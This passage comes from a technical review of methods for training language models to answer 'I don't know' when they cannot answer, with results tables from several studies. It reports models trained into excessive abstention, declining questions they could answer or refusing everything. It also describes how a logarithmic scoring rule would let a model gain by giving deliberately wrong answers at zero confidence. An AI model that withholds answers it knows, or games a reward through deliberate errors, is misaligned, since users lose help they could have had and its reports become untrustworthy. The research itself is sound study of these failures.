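| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54–66% | 0–12% | 22–46% |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than either older model. But it still guesses often. It gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the 32% of questions it didn't get fully right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives at least 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, and between 2 and 14 fewer correct ones. Some of that difference may reflect what the two models know rather than how cautious they are.

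A low hallucination rate alone is less impressive. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the leaderboard, at 1%. It must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer, and a model that small probably couldn't answer most of the questions.

The 2025 finding that leading models almost never abstain is therefore out of date, at least for obscure facts. The stronger claim, that prompts can't change this, was already doubtful on GPQA, and the *Nature* experiment contradicts it for moderate stakes. High stakes remain a problem, because the four models in that experiment answered too often when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, and none of the newer results involve a stated penalty that large. If AA-Omniscience deducted three points for each wrong answer and Fable 5.1 answered as it does now, the model would score about 2, barely better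 than if it declined every question.

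## Training by example

A prompt can only ask a model to abstain, whereas fine-tuning can show it when to do so. The example replies have to fit the model, because "I don't know" is only a good reply if this particular model can't answer the question. Developers therefore test the model before they write its training examples:

1. They ask the untrained model each question several times, often ten, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
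2. They check the answers against a key and work out what share is right.
3. If the share reaches a chosen cut-off, they label the question "known" and keep a correct answer as the target. Otherwise they label it "unknown" and make "I don't know" the target.
4. They fine-tune the model on the mixture.

### Two early versions

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each question only once. Their main method keeps the correct answer as the target even for unknown questions and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A variant replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known."

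They tested this variant on LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, using ParaRel, a set of simple questions such as which country someone is a citizen of. The original model got 42% right and 58% wrong. The trained model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, which makes 38% right and 6% wrong overall. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, right answers fell from 41% to 24% and wrong ones from 59% to 18%. The trained model declined about 57% of the MMLU questions. Random guessing would have got a quarter of those right, or about 14% of the whole set, so most of the 17-point drop in right answers may have been the loss of lucky guesses.

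Models trained with the main method also declined 87–99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. But these tests included no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 Chat 13B each question ten times. They trained it on 8,000 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, half of which it had answered correctly and half incorrectly. In the table, a question is "unknown" if neither the original nor the trained model answered it correctly.

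| Method | Previously right, now declined | Unknown, declined | Right, of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt only | 12.5% | 33.8% | 64.7% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 9.9% | 47.7% | 71.3% |
| Also trained to state its confidence in words | 10.7% | 58.9% | 73.3% |
| Trained on all ten attempts | 15.9% | 67.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with the prompt, the basic training made the model decline more of the questions it couldn't answer and fewer of those it could. A stricter response criterion alone would have made it decline more of both, so the training must have helped the model choose which questions to decline.

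The last column understates how many right answers the model lost. The basic training made it decline 9.9% of the questions it used to get right, or about 7 per 100 questions overall, yet the total fell by only 2.4 points. The difference must have come from new right answers and from replies that apologized for not knowing but then gave the right answer, which Yang and colleagues also counted.

### Sorting questions by what the original model did

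An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use a table that keeps these changes apart. They call a question known if the original model got it right and unknown if it got it wrong, then count what the trained model does with each kind. Here is the table for two invented models, both trained from an original that got 60 of 100 questions right:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
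| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, 60 known questions | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Model A, 40 unknown questions | – | 20 | 20 |
| Model B, 60 known questions | 38 | 2 | 20 |
| Model B, 40 unknown questions | – | 8 | 32 |

A common overall score adds the number of correct answers to the number of unknown questions declined, which gives both models 70. Model A removed 20 fabrications and withheld 8 correct answers, while model B removed 32 and withheld 20. Model B therefore avoids 12 more fabrications than A but loses 12 more correct answers, and the score doesn't measure whether that trade is worthwhile. Each model also answers two known questions wrong, which is a loss of ability rather than excessive caution.

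An and Xu applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B and tested it on TriviaQA. Their published scores imply that, per 100 questions, the trained model declined to answer at least 35 of the 68 it knew the answer to and about 24 of the 32 it didn't. The training removed most of the fabrications, but also at least half of the correct answers.

The table has no category for unknown questions that the trained model gets right, although there can be many. It also counts a lucky guess by the original model as knowledge.

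### Where to put the cut-off

Yang and colleagues used a cut-off of 10%, counting a question as known if the model got it right once in ten attempts. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, required ten out of ten. By the payoff formula, the 10% cut-off suits a user for whom the penalty for a wrong answer is a ninth of the reward for a right one, while the 100% cut-off suits a user who accepts no risk of error.

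Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is also a strict standard. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so about two-thirds of such questions would have "I don't know" as their target.

This may explain why Cheng and colleagues saw a much larger drop in correct answers after training. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B, a smaller version of Yang's model, and also trained and tested it on TriviaQA. The untrained model got 37% of the questions right when its prompt allowed "I don't know", and the trained model got 29% right. The trained model declined to answer 43% of the questions that the untrained model had got right in all ten attempts.

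That figure understates the loss, because Cheng and colleagues count a refusal as a success even if the model used to get the question right nine times out of ten. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found that the original model gets 54% of the test questions right when it answers each one once. Measured against that 54%, the training removed about 25 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions.

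Training on all ten attempts removes the need for a cut-off. If four of the ten attempts are right, the training data pairs the question with the answer four times and with "I don't know" six times. Yang and colleagues found that this made the model decline more questions, both known and unknown. Cheng and colleagues instead added a second training stage that used pairs of replies. For known questions, this stage taught the model to prefer the right answer to "I don't know". Right answers rose from 29% to 39% of questions, but correct refusals fell from 46% to 39%.

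### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of two questions. If researchers ask each question once, as in R-Tuning, they may label one known and the other unknown by chance. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer one and decline the other, even though it is equally likely to be right on both.

Zhu and colleagues looked for similar questions with conflicting labels by comparing the activations that each question produces. Many unknown questions produced activations very similar to those of a known question. Zhu and colleagues argue that this leads models to decline questions they could answer. But conflicting labels alone should also lead models to answer questions they should decline. The models may have leaned towards declining because their training data had four unknown questions for every known one.

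To remedy these conflicts, they kept the known questions that the model answered most consistently and the unknown ones that it answered least consistently. On questions without answer options, this brought back 4 or 5 right answers per 100, along with 2 to 16 wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, it removed another 4 to 6 right answers.

*GRAIT* (2025) keeps the conflicting examples but reweights them, giving a don't-know example more weight if learning from it would help the model decline other unknown questions without pushing it to decline known ones. Similarly, models that refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to a resemblance between the two kinds of request that the model learns in pretraining, and trains the model to tell them apart.

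### Knowledge that changes during training

The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change what it knows. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Afterward, the probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 50%, counting even tiny rises. On TriviaQA, their figures imply that only 12–23% of such questions improved.

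*R-Tuning* suggests that the effect can be large. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on the correct answers to all the ParaRel training questions, its share of right answers on the test questions rose from 42% to 67%. Some of the improvement may have come only from learning the form of answer the test expected. Either way, the model could learn to answer many of the questions it had first got wrong. The version trained to say "I don't know" got only 38% right. Per 100 questions, it gave 28 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones than the ordinarily fine-tuned version, a much worse tradeoff than the comparison with the original model suggests.

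Zhu and colleagues tried to stop models from declining questions they could answer by leaving out of training any unknown questions on which the model improved during a trial run. On its own, this step reduced right answers in all eight comparisons with the standard method. Their full method, which also selects questions by consistency, reduced them in seven of the eight. For Llama 3 on MMLU, right answers fell from 64% to 53% and wrong ones from 22% to 10%. Many users would accept that exchange, but the method was meant to preserve right answers.

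### Learning what a hard question looks like

A model could learn to decline questions that look hard without consulting its own uncertainty at all. This would work well on questions like those in its training set and badly elsewhere. An and Xu's results fit this pattern. They trained Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on ParaRel questions only, then tested it on four sets:

| Test | Original model, right | After R-Tuning, right |
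| --- | --- | --- |
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% |

After training, the model lost over three-quarters of its right answers on SciQ and about 60% on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5 7B lost similar shares. The original model knew more about these questions than about the ParaRel ones, so a model that relied on its own uncertainty should have kept more of its right answers on them. The models may have treated any unfamiliar kind of question as one they couldn't answer.

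Training on a wider range of questions seems to help. Yang and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained model on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly. After the basic training, it still got 96% right. With training on stated confidence, it declined 80–87% of questions about who wrote scientific papers from 2023, which were too recent for it to know. With only a prompt, it declined 29%. These questions all had the same form, though, so the model may have recognized the type of question rather than its own ignorance.

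Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. They trained Llama 2 on labels based on what other models knew, which reflect how hard questions are for models in general. Llama 2 answered only 11% of the questions when trained on labels from a model called Baichuan2, compared with 35% when trained on its own labels. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 84% and 83% respectively. If training on Baichuan2's labels had led it to keep only its surest answers, its accuracy should have been much higher. This suggests that a model learns less well which questions to answer when the labels come from another model. Baichuan2's labels also included more don't-knows, which probably explains much of why Llama 2 answered fewer questions.

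### Can another prompt recover a withheld fact?

When a trained model says "I don't know" to a question it used to get right, it may still be able to answer it correctly. In R-Tuning's main version, the model gives its answer before saying that it is unsure, so users can still see it. Counting the correct answers among those marked unsure would also show directly how many correct answers are lost to abstention.

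In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a single model on labels from every cut-off and put a "confidence level" in the prompt. The model declines many questions when the level is low, but answers more of them and gets more right when it is high. The same model can therefore state a fact under one prompt that it withholds under another. But it was trained on answers to those kinds of questions at the high levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained only to decline them would still answer.

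*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence from a small IBM model, Granite 3.3 2B. The researchers first trained it to say "I don't know" to medical exam questions it had got wrong, after which it said so about 60% of the time. They then trained it with a reward that slightly penalized abstaining. The model ended up answering 47% of the questions correctly, the same as the original model, and saying "I don't know" to 8%. Jha and colleagues write that the model couldn't recover from the damage done by the first round of training, but it apparently did recover on these questions.

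On mathematics problems, making the model answer did not recover the lost correct answers. When the penalty for abstaining was almost as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the model declined only 5% of the problems but got 25% right, compared with 50% before training. Training may have damaged the reasoning that mathematics requires while leaving most medical facts in place. The figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions, but a drop from 50% to 25% is too large to be chance.

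Fine-tuning can also make a model lose correct answers even when the training data has no don't-know examples. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on TriviaQA questions with only the correct answers, and its share of right answers on new questions fell from 67% to 55%. When they included don't-know examples, it fell to 45%. More than half of that 22-point drop might therefore have happened without those examples, and a new prompt may not bring those answers back.

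None of these papers includes the obvious test of asking a model trained in the usual way for its best guess whenever it declines to answer, as Zong and colleagues did in their work on prompts. Researchers would have to compare these guesses with the original model's answers, because a prompt that can recover a fact can also bring back fabrications.

### Mixing known and unknown questions

In training, as in the interviewer's practice questions about dogs, known questions show that "I don't know" isn't always the right reply. They only work if the particular respondent can answer them. A developer who uses labels based on what another model can answer makes the same mistake as an interviewer who praises a child for saying "I don't know" to a question the child can answer.

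The proportion of don't-know examples probably matters more for models than for children. A child hears two practice questions and an explanation of the rule, while a model sees thousands of examples and can learn from them how often to abstain. When Jha and colleagues labeled a random 30% of the training questions "I don't know", regardless of what the model knew, it gave that answer about 30% of the time. They suggest limiting don't-know examples to 20–30% when the labels come from the model's own mistakes. Yang and colleagues' model lost relatively few correct answers with an even split, so the best proportion probably also depends on the labels.

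Practice questions for children also avoid borderline cases. The child has no idea what the interviewer's dog is called but is certain whether they have a dog themselves. Training sets for models include many questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and developers who use a cut-off have to classify these as either known or unknown. They could leave these questions out, as Zhu and colleagues partly did, but the model would then get no practice on the questions where deciding whether to answer is hardest.

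## Training by reward

Training by example requires developers to label in advance which questions a model should decline, and those labels go out of date if the model later learns the answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels because it scores the replies the model gives during training, with an abstention scoring lower than a right answer but higher than a wrong one. If the model learns a fact during training, its answers begin to score higher than "I don't know".

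### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and an abstention earns *r*, which may be negative. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average. This is more than *r*, and so better than abstaining, when

*p* > (*r* + λ) / (1 + λ).

When *r* = 0, this is the same threshold as for witnesses who lose λ points for a mistake. The formula gives the distance from the penalty to *r* as a fraction of the distance from the penalty to the reward. If a wrong answer earns −1 and a right one earns 1, an abstention worth 0 is halfway between them, so the threshold is 50%. An abstention worth 0.5 is three-quarters of the way, so the threshold is 75%. Keeping the abstention at 0 and raising the penalty to 3 also gives 75%. Ordinary training scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, which makes the threshold zero.

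### One question in one training step

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model replies to the same question several times, and the method compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model gives eight replies, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know".

| Reply | Number | Reward with three outcomes | Difference from average | Reward with two outcomes | Difference from average |
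| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.375 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Don't know | 1 | 0 | +0.375 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.625 | −1 | −0.5 |

Training then makes replies with a positive difference more likely and the others less likely. With three outcomes, training raises the probability of the right answers most, but it also raises the probability of "I don't know". With two outcomes, it lowers the probability of "I don't know" as much as that of a wrong answer.

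If the model had given five right answers and two wrong ones, the average reward would have been +0.375, and the same three-outcome reward would have made "I don't know" less likely. Abstaining becomes more likely whenever the share of right answers among the substantive replies is below the threshold in the formula. The group is therefore a small, noisy test of whether the model can answer the question. A model that is right 60% of the time will give more wrong answers than right ones in 29% of groups with seven answers. Over many steps, these misjudgments should mostly cancel out.

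Some groups of eight replies teach the model nothing about when to abstain. If all eight are "I don't know", they earn the same reward and nothing changes. If none are, there is no abstention to make more likely, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the size of the penalty may also have no effect. Its scoring rule always gives a right answer one point more than a wrong one, so a stricter threshold lowers every answer's reward by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged.

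A model that abstains more after such training may have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or only more cautious. We can find out which by comparing its resolution, or its accuracy at the same coverage, before and after training.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two open models with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages that may contain the answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG test questions, as percentages of all questions.

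| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without web pages: untrained | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Without web pages: two outcomes | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Without web pages: R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Without web pages: three outcomes | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| With web pages: untrained | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| With web pages: two outcomes | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| With web pages: R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
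| With web pages: three outcomes | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

With web pages, the three-outcome model gave more right answers than the untrained model. The two-outcome model is a better comparison for judging the effect of abstention, because its training differed only in the value of an abstention. The trade-off relative to that model was very good, with about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions but 20 fewer wrong answers with web pages and 41 fewer without them.

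The loss of right answers was larger on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions that neither model had trained on. With retrieved text, the two-outcome model got 26.1% right and 73.7% wrong, while the three-outcome model got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong. The three-outcome model gave over 40% fewer right answers, but few users would want the two-outcome model, which was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

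The three-outcome model clearly didn't choose at random which questions to decline. In the test without web pages, it gave 38.7 right answers per 100 questions, whereas the two-outcome model would have kept only 23.5 if it had skipped 45% of the questions at random. It is less clear that training improved monitoring. When Wei and colleagues sampled several replies from the untrained model and took the most common one, it too gave fewer wrong answers and abstained more. The untrained model therefore already had some of the information needed to decide when to abstain. To see whether training added any, we would need the untrained model's accuracy when it answers only the 55% of questions on which its replies agree most.

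The comparison with R-Tuning probably makes training by example look worse than it is. This version of R-Tuning counted a question as unknown only if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts, so the training taught the model to answer many questions it almost always got wrong. A 50% cut-off would have matched the threshold that the rewards set.

Some of the improvement came from better answers, not from abstention. Questions like "Which is larger, A or B?" can lead a model to pick one of the options. On these, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, so the model mostly replaced wrong answers with right ones.

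Wei and colleagues also tried adding the labels that training by example relies on. They gave a full point for abstaining on questions the model had never got right before training. This made the results slightly worse, with 54.6% right and 21.9% wrong. They think the labels became outdated as the model learned during training. With a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the standard rewards cut wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3%, while right answers fell only from 58.5% to 57.9%.

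### How much an abstention should earn

In another set of runs, Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining and tested Llama with web pages again.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 7.5. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced right answers by another 6.1 and wrong answers by another 3.6. Koriat and Goldsmith's simulated witness showed the same pattern when she became stricter, so the reward seems to move the model's criterion much as the formula predicts.

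Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but this is partly because their test score also gives nothing for an abstention. If it gave half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2.

Jha and colleagues varied the same reward for two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A wrong answer earned −1.

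| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen: right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

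With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model abstained at all. At that reward, the formula gives a threshold of 25%, which is how often a blind guess among four options is right, so even a model that knows nothing gains nothing by abstaining.

Rewards of 0 and 0.3 each had very different effects on the two models. Before training, 48% of Granite's answers were correct, just below the 50% threshold, while 71% of Qwen's were correct, above every threshold in the table. A developer can't copy a reward from one model to another and expect the same amount of caution.

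Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of right ones. For Qwen, this holds only if we ignore how the untrained model performed when it could abstain. Compared with that model, training with a reward of 0 removed about 10 right answers per 100 questions and almost no wrong ones. A reward of 0.3 removed 17 of each. Skipping as many extra questions at random would have removed about 24 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so Qwen still selected questions to some extent. The test had only about 100 questions, so all these figures are uncertain by several points, but they are no evidence that training improved monitoring.

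### Different penalties, different models

Mohamadi and colleagues keep the reward for abstaining at 0 and vary the penalty for wrong answers instead. They call this "Reinforced Hesitation" and train a separate model for each penalty. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained with no penalty solved about 84% of the puzzles and got about 15% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got at most 3% wrong. The models trained with penalties between 1 and 10 declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but few of the easy ones.

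They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the results on 2,538 problems with 16 attempts at each.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave one fewer right answer per 100 problems and five fewer wrong ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed about 25 more right answers and only 3.5 more wrong ones. This still improves the score under a penalty of 10, because about 88% of the answers that disappeared were right, which is below the 91% threshold. Under that penalty, the model trained with a penalty of 10 earns 35 points per 100 problems, and the model trained with a penalty of 1 earns 25.

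More tries recovered many of the withheld answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 up to 64 tries, stopping at its first answer, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about four in five of the new answers were right. A language model's output is partly random, so its reasoning varies between tries and a later one may succeed after an earlier one fails. Retrying may work less well for factual questions, which often can't be answered by reasoning.

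Developers can also pass a question along a chain of models, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first answer. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, slightly better on both counts than the model with no penalty alone. It used 1.58 attempts per problem on average. Without the no-penalty model, which comes last, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and declined 4.6%.

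### Models that always abstain

Granite declined every medical question when an abstention earned 0.3, and the puzzle model declined every puzzle when the penalty was 20. A high threshold doesn't fully explain this. When an abstention earned 0, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. That is above the 65% accuracy needed to justify answering when an abstention earned 0.3, so Granite should have kept answering at least some of them.

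This seems to happen because the model learns to abstain faster than it learns to solve problems. Early in training, it is rarely right, so "I don't know" gets more reward on average than trying to answer. As the model abstains more, its groups of replies contain fewer right answers to learn from. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, 92% of its groups of eight replies will contain no right answer.

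The puzzle model with a penalty of 10 came close to this. After 80 training steps, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10% of them. The model with a penalty of 20 never recovered.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically and propose a remedy. In their scoring, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *c*, so the threshold is *c*. They prove that under ordinary training, the expected change to the model shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 100%. Training therefore does almost nothing to move a model that almost always abstains back towards answering, even if answering would earn it more.

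Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − *c*) log(chance of a right answer) + *c* log(chance of avoiding a wrong one).

A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so a model that never gives right answers scores very poorly, and training pushes it strongly to improve. In practice, the method divides the credit for right answers by the number of right answers in the group, and the credit for avoiding errors by the number of replies without an error. In a group with three abstentions and five wrong answers, with *c* = 0.5, ordinary training puts each abstention 0.31 above the average, and the new method puts it 0.10 above. A single right answer among seven abstentions is 0.44 above the average with either method. Abstentions therefore spread more slowly under the new method, while right answers are still reinforced as strongly as in ordinary training.

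Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems with *c* = 0.4. With the ordinary method, the model ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it got 21% right and abstained on 58%. They also used a small maze task in which a program could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. Programs trained with the ordinary method retreated every time when *c* was 0.3 or more, and hardly ever when it was 0.1. The range of useful values for *c* is therefore narrow, and it probably differs for every model and task.

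Poor grading can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule-based check instead of a language model, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rules presumably rejected many correct answers because of their wording. If a check rejects half of a model's correct answers, an answer that is 60% likely to be right earns a reward only 30% of the time, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

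### Models that never learn to abstain

The opposite failure occurs when a model hardly ever says "I don't know" before training. Untrained Granite abstained on 0.03% of mathematics problems, even though Jha and colleagues had told it to answer only if certain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention. Training with a reward of −0.25 raised right answers from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained.

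GracefulRL can't fix this by itself, because it too can only reward replies that appear in the group. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on some don't-know examples before training it with rewards. Jha and colleagues did this with the random labels described in the previous section. Granite then answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 39%.

They describe this as halving the wrong answers while lowering accuracy by only about 10 points, but that comparison is with the untrained model. Compared with the model trained only with rewards, it gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. If the reward-only model had skipped 39% of the problems at random, it would have given 26 fewer right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones, so the new model did worse than chance. It had learned from the random labels to say "I don't know", but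 apparently not when to say it, and training on them may also have made it worse at mathematics.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number with every answer and let the user choose the threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with a method called RLCR. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

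Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. If the model states 70%, it earns 0.91 when right and loses 0.49 when wrong, for an average reward of 0.49. If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 when right and loses 0.81 when wrong, and the average falls to 0.45. Stating 50% also gives an average of 0.45. The model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then that chance squared, so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average.

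Under this rule, which uses a squared penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns exactly zero, which is never better on average than an honest attempt. Many forecasters instead use a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit. With that penalty, an honest answer that is 50% likely to be right earns −0.19 on average. A model could then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

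Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also tested the model on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Test | Reward | Right | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
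| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The AUROC measures resolution, and the calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training with the new reward greatly improved the stated confidence, with almost no loss of right answers. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence hardly helped, so the improvement came mostly from the reward.

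This is much better evidence of improved monitoring than a higher rate of abstention. But on HotpotQA, the probabilities the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence. Training may therefore have taught the model to report information that those probabilities already contained. On the other sets, the probabilities reached only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR, so training seems to have added information there.

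The results were weaker when the training questions came from mathematics. On other subjects, the AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.52 after ordinary training. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 examples of how to analyze its uncertainty raised the AUROC to 0.66, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 51% to 44%. The model's stated confidence also remained too high on unfamiliar subjects, so a user who accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence will get more mistakes than expected.

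### One model for different stakes

A single penalty can't suit every use, and training a separate model for each one takes a lot of compute. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for all penalties by stating the penalty in the prompt and varying it between 0 and 10 during training. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better. The researchers suspect that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

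Arora and colleagues had much more success in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 4B with GracefulRL on five levels of caution, described in words. The boldest instruction was to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious, with *c* = 0.8, included the phrase "avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, moving from the boldest to the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

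The model got at most 21% of the problems right under the boldest instruction and 18% under the most cautious one. With the cautious instruction, it therefore lost about one in seven right answers and avoided nearly nine in ten wrong answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare and most of the answers it withheld were wrong.

Even so, the cautious model answered too often to maximize its reward. At most 67% of its answers were right, below the 80% threshold, so it would have scored higher by declining every problem. AIME is probably harder than most of the problems the model trained on, and the model may not have adjusted its confidence enough. Most users would still prefer it to a model that declines everything.

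It isn't clear why this worked so much better than stating a penalty. Arora and colleagues used a different training objective, a different model, and verbal instructions instead of a number. Training with GracefulRL on stated penalties would separate these explanations.

RLCR also lets users adjust caution, by ignoring answers below a confidence level they choose. On mathematics, Arora and colleagues' model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a model trained with RLCR at every level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues found that direct training on abstention also beat a version of RLCR whenever mistakes carried a penalty. These results don't prove that direct training improves monitoring more, because it may also have made the models better at mathematics. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare how many problems each model solves when it must answer all of them.

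In one task, rewarding caution led to more successes. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where it could finish the board, hit a mine, or survive without finishing. With no reward for surviving, it finished 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. When surviving earned half a point, it finished 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that careful moves lead to positions from which the game is easier to finish. Caution can't help in this way when a model answers a question in a single step.

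### Training a separate judge

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also from October 2026, compares reward training with leaving the answering model unchanged and using a second component to decide which answers to show. The researchers used Qwen3 14B and trivia questions, with thresholds of 65% and 85% that hadn't appeared in training. They ran each of four versions of reward training three times. For the second component, one option was a "learned judge", a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. For a simpler filter, they asked the untrained model whether its own answer was true and converted its reply into a probability.

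| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Best version of reward training | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| Simple filter | 16% | 5% | 80% |
| Learned judge | 26% | 4% | 69% |

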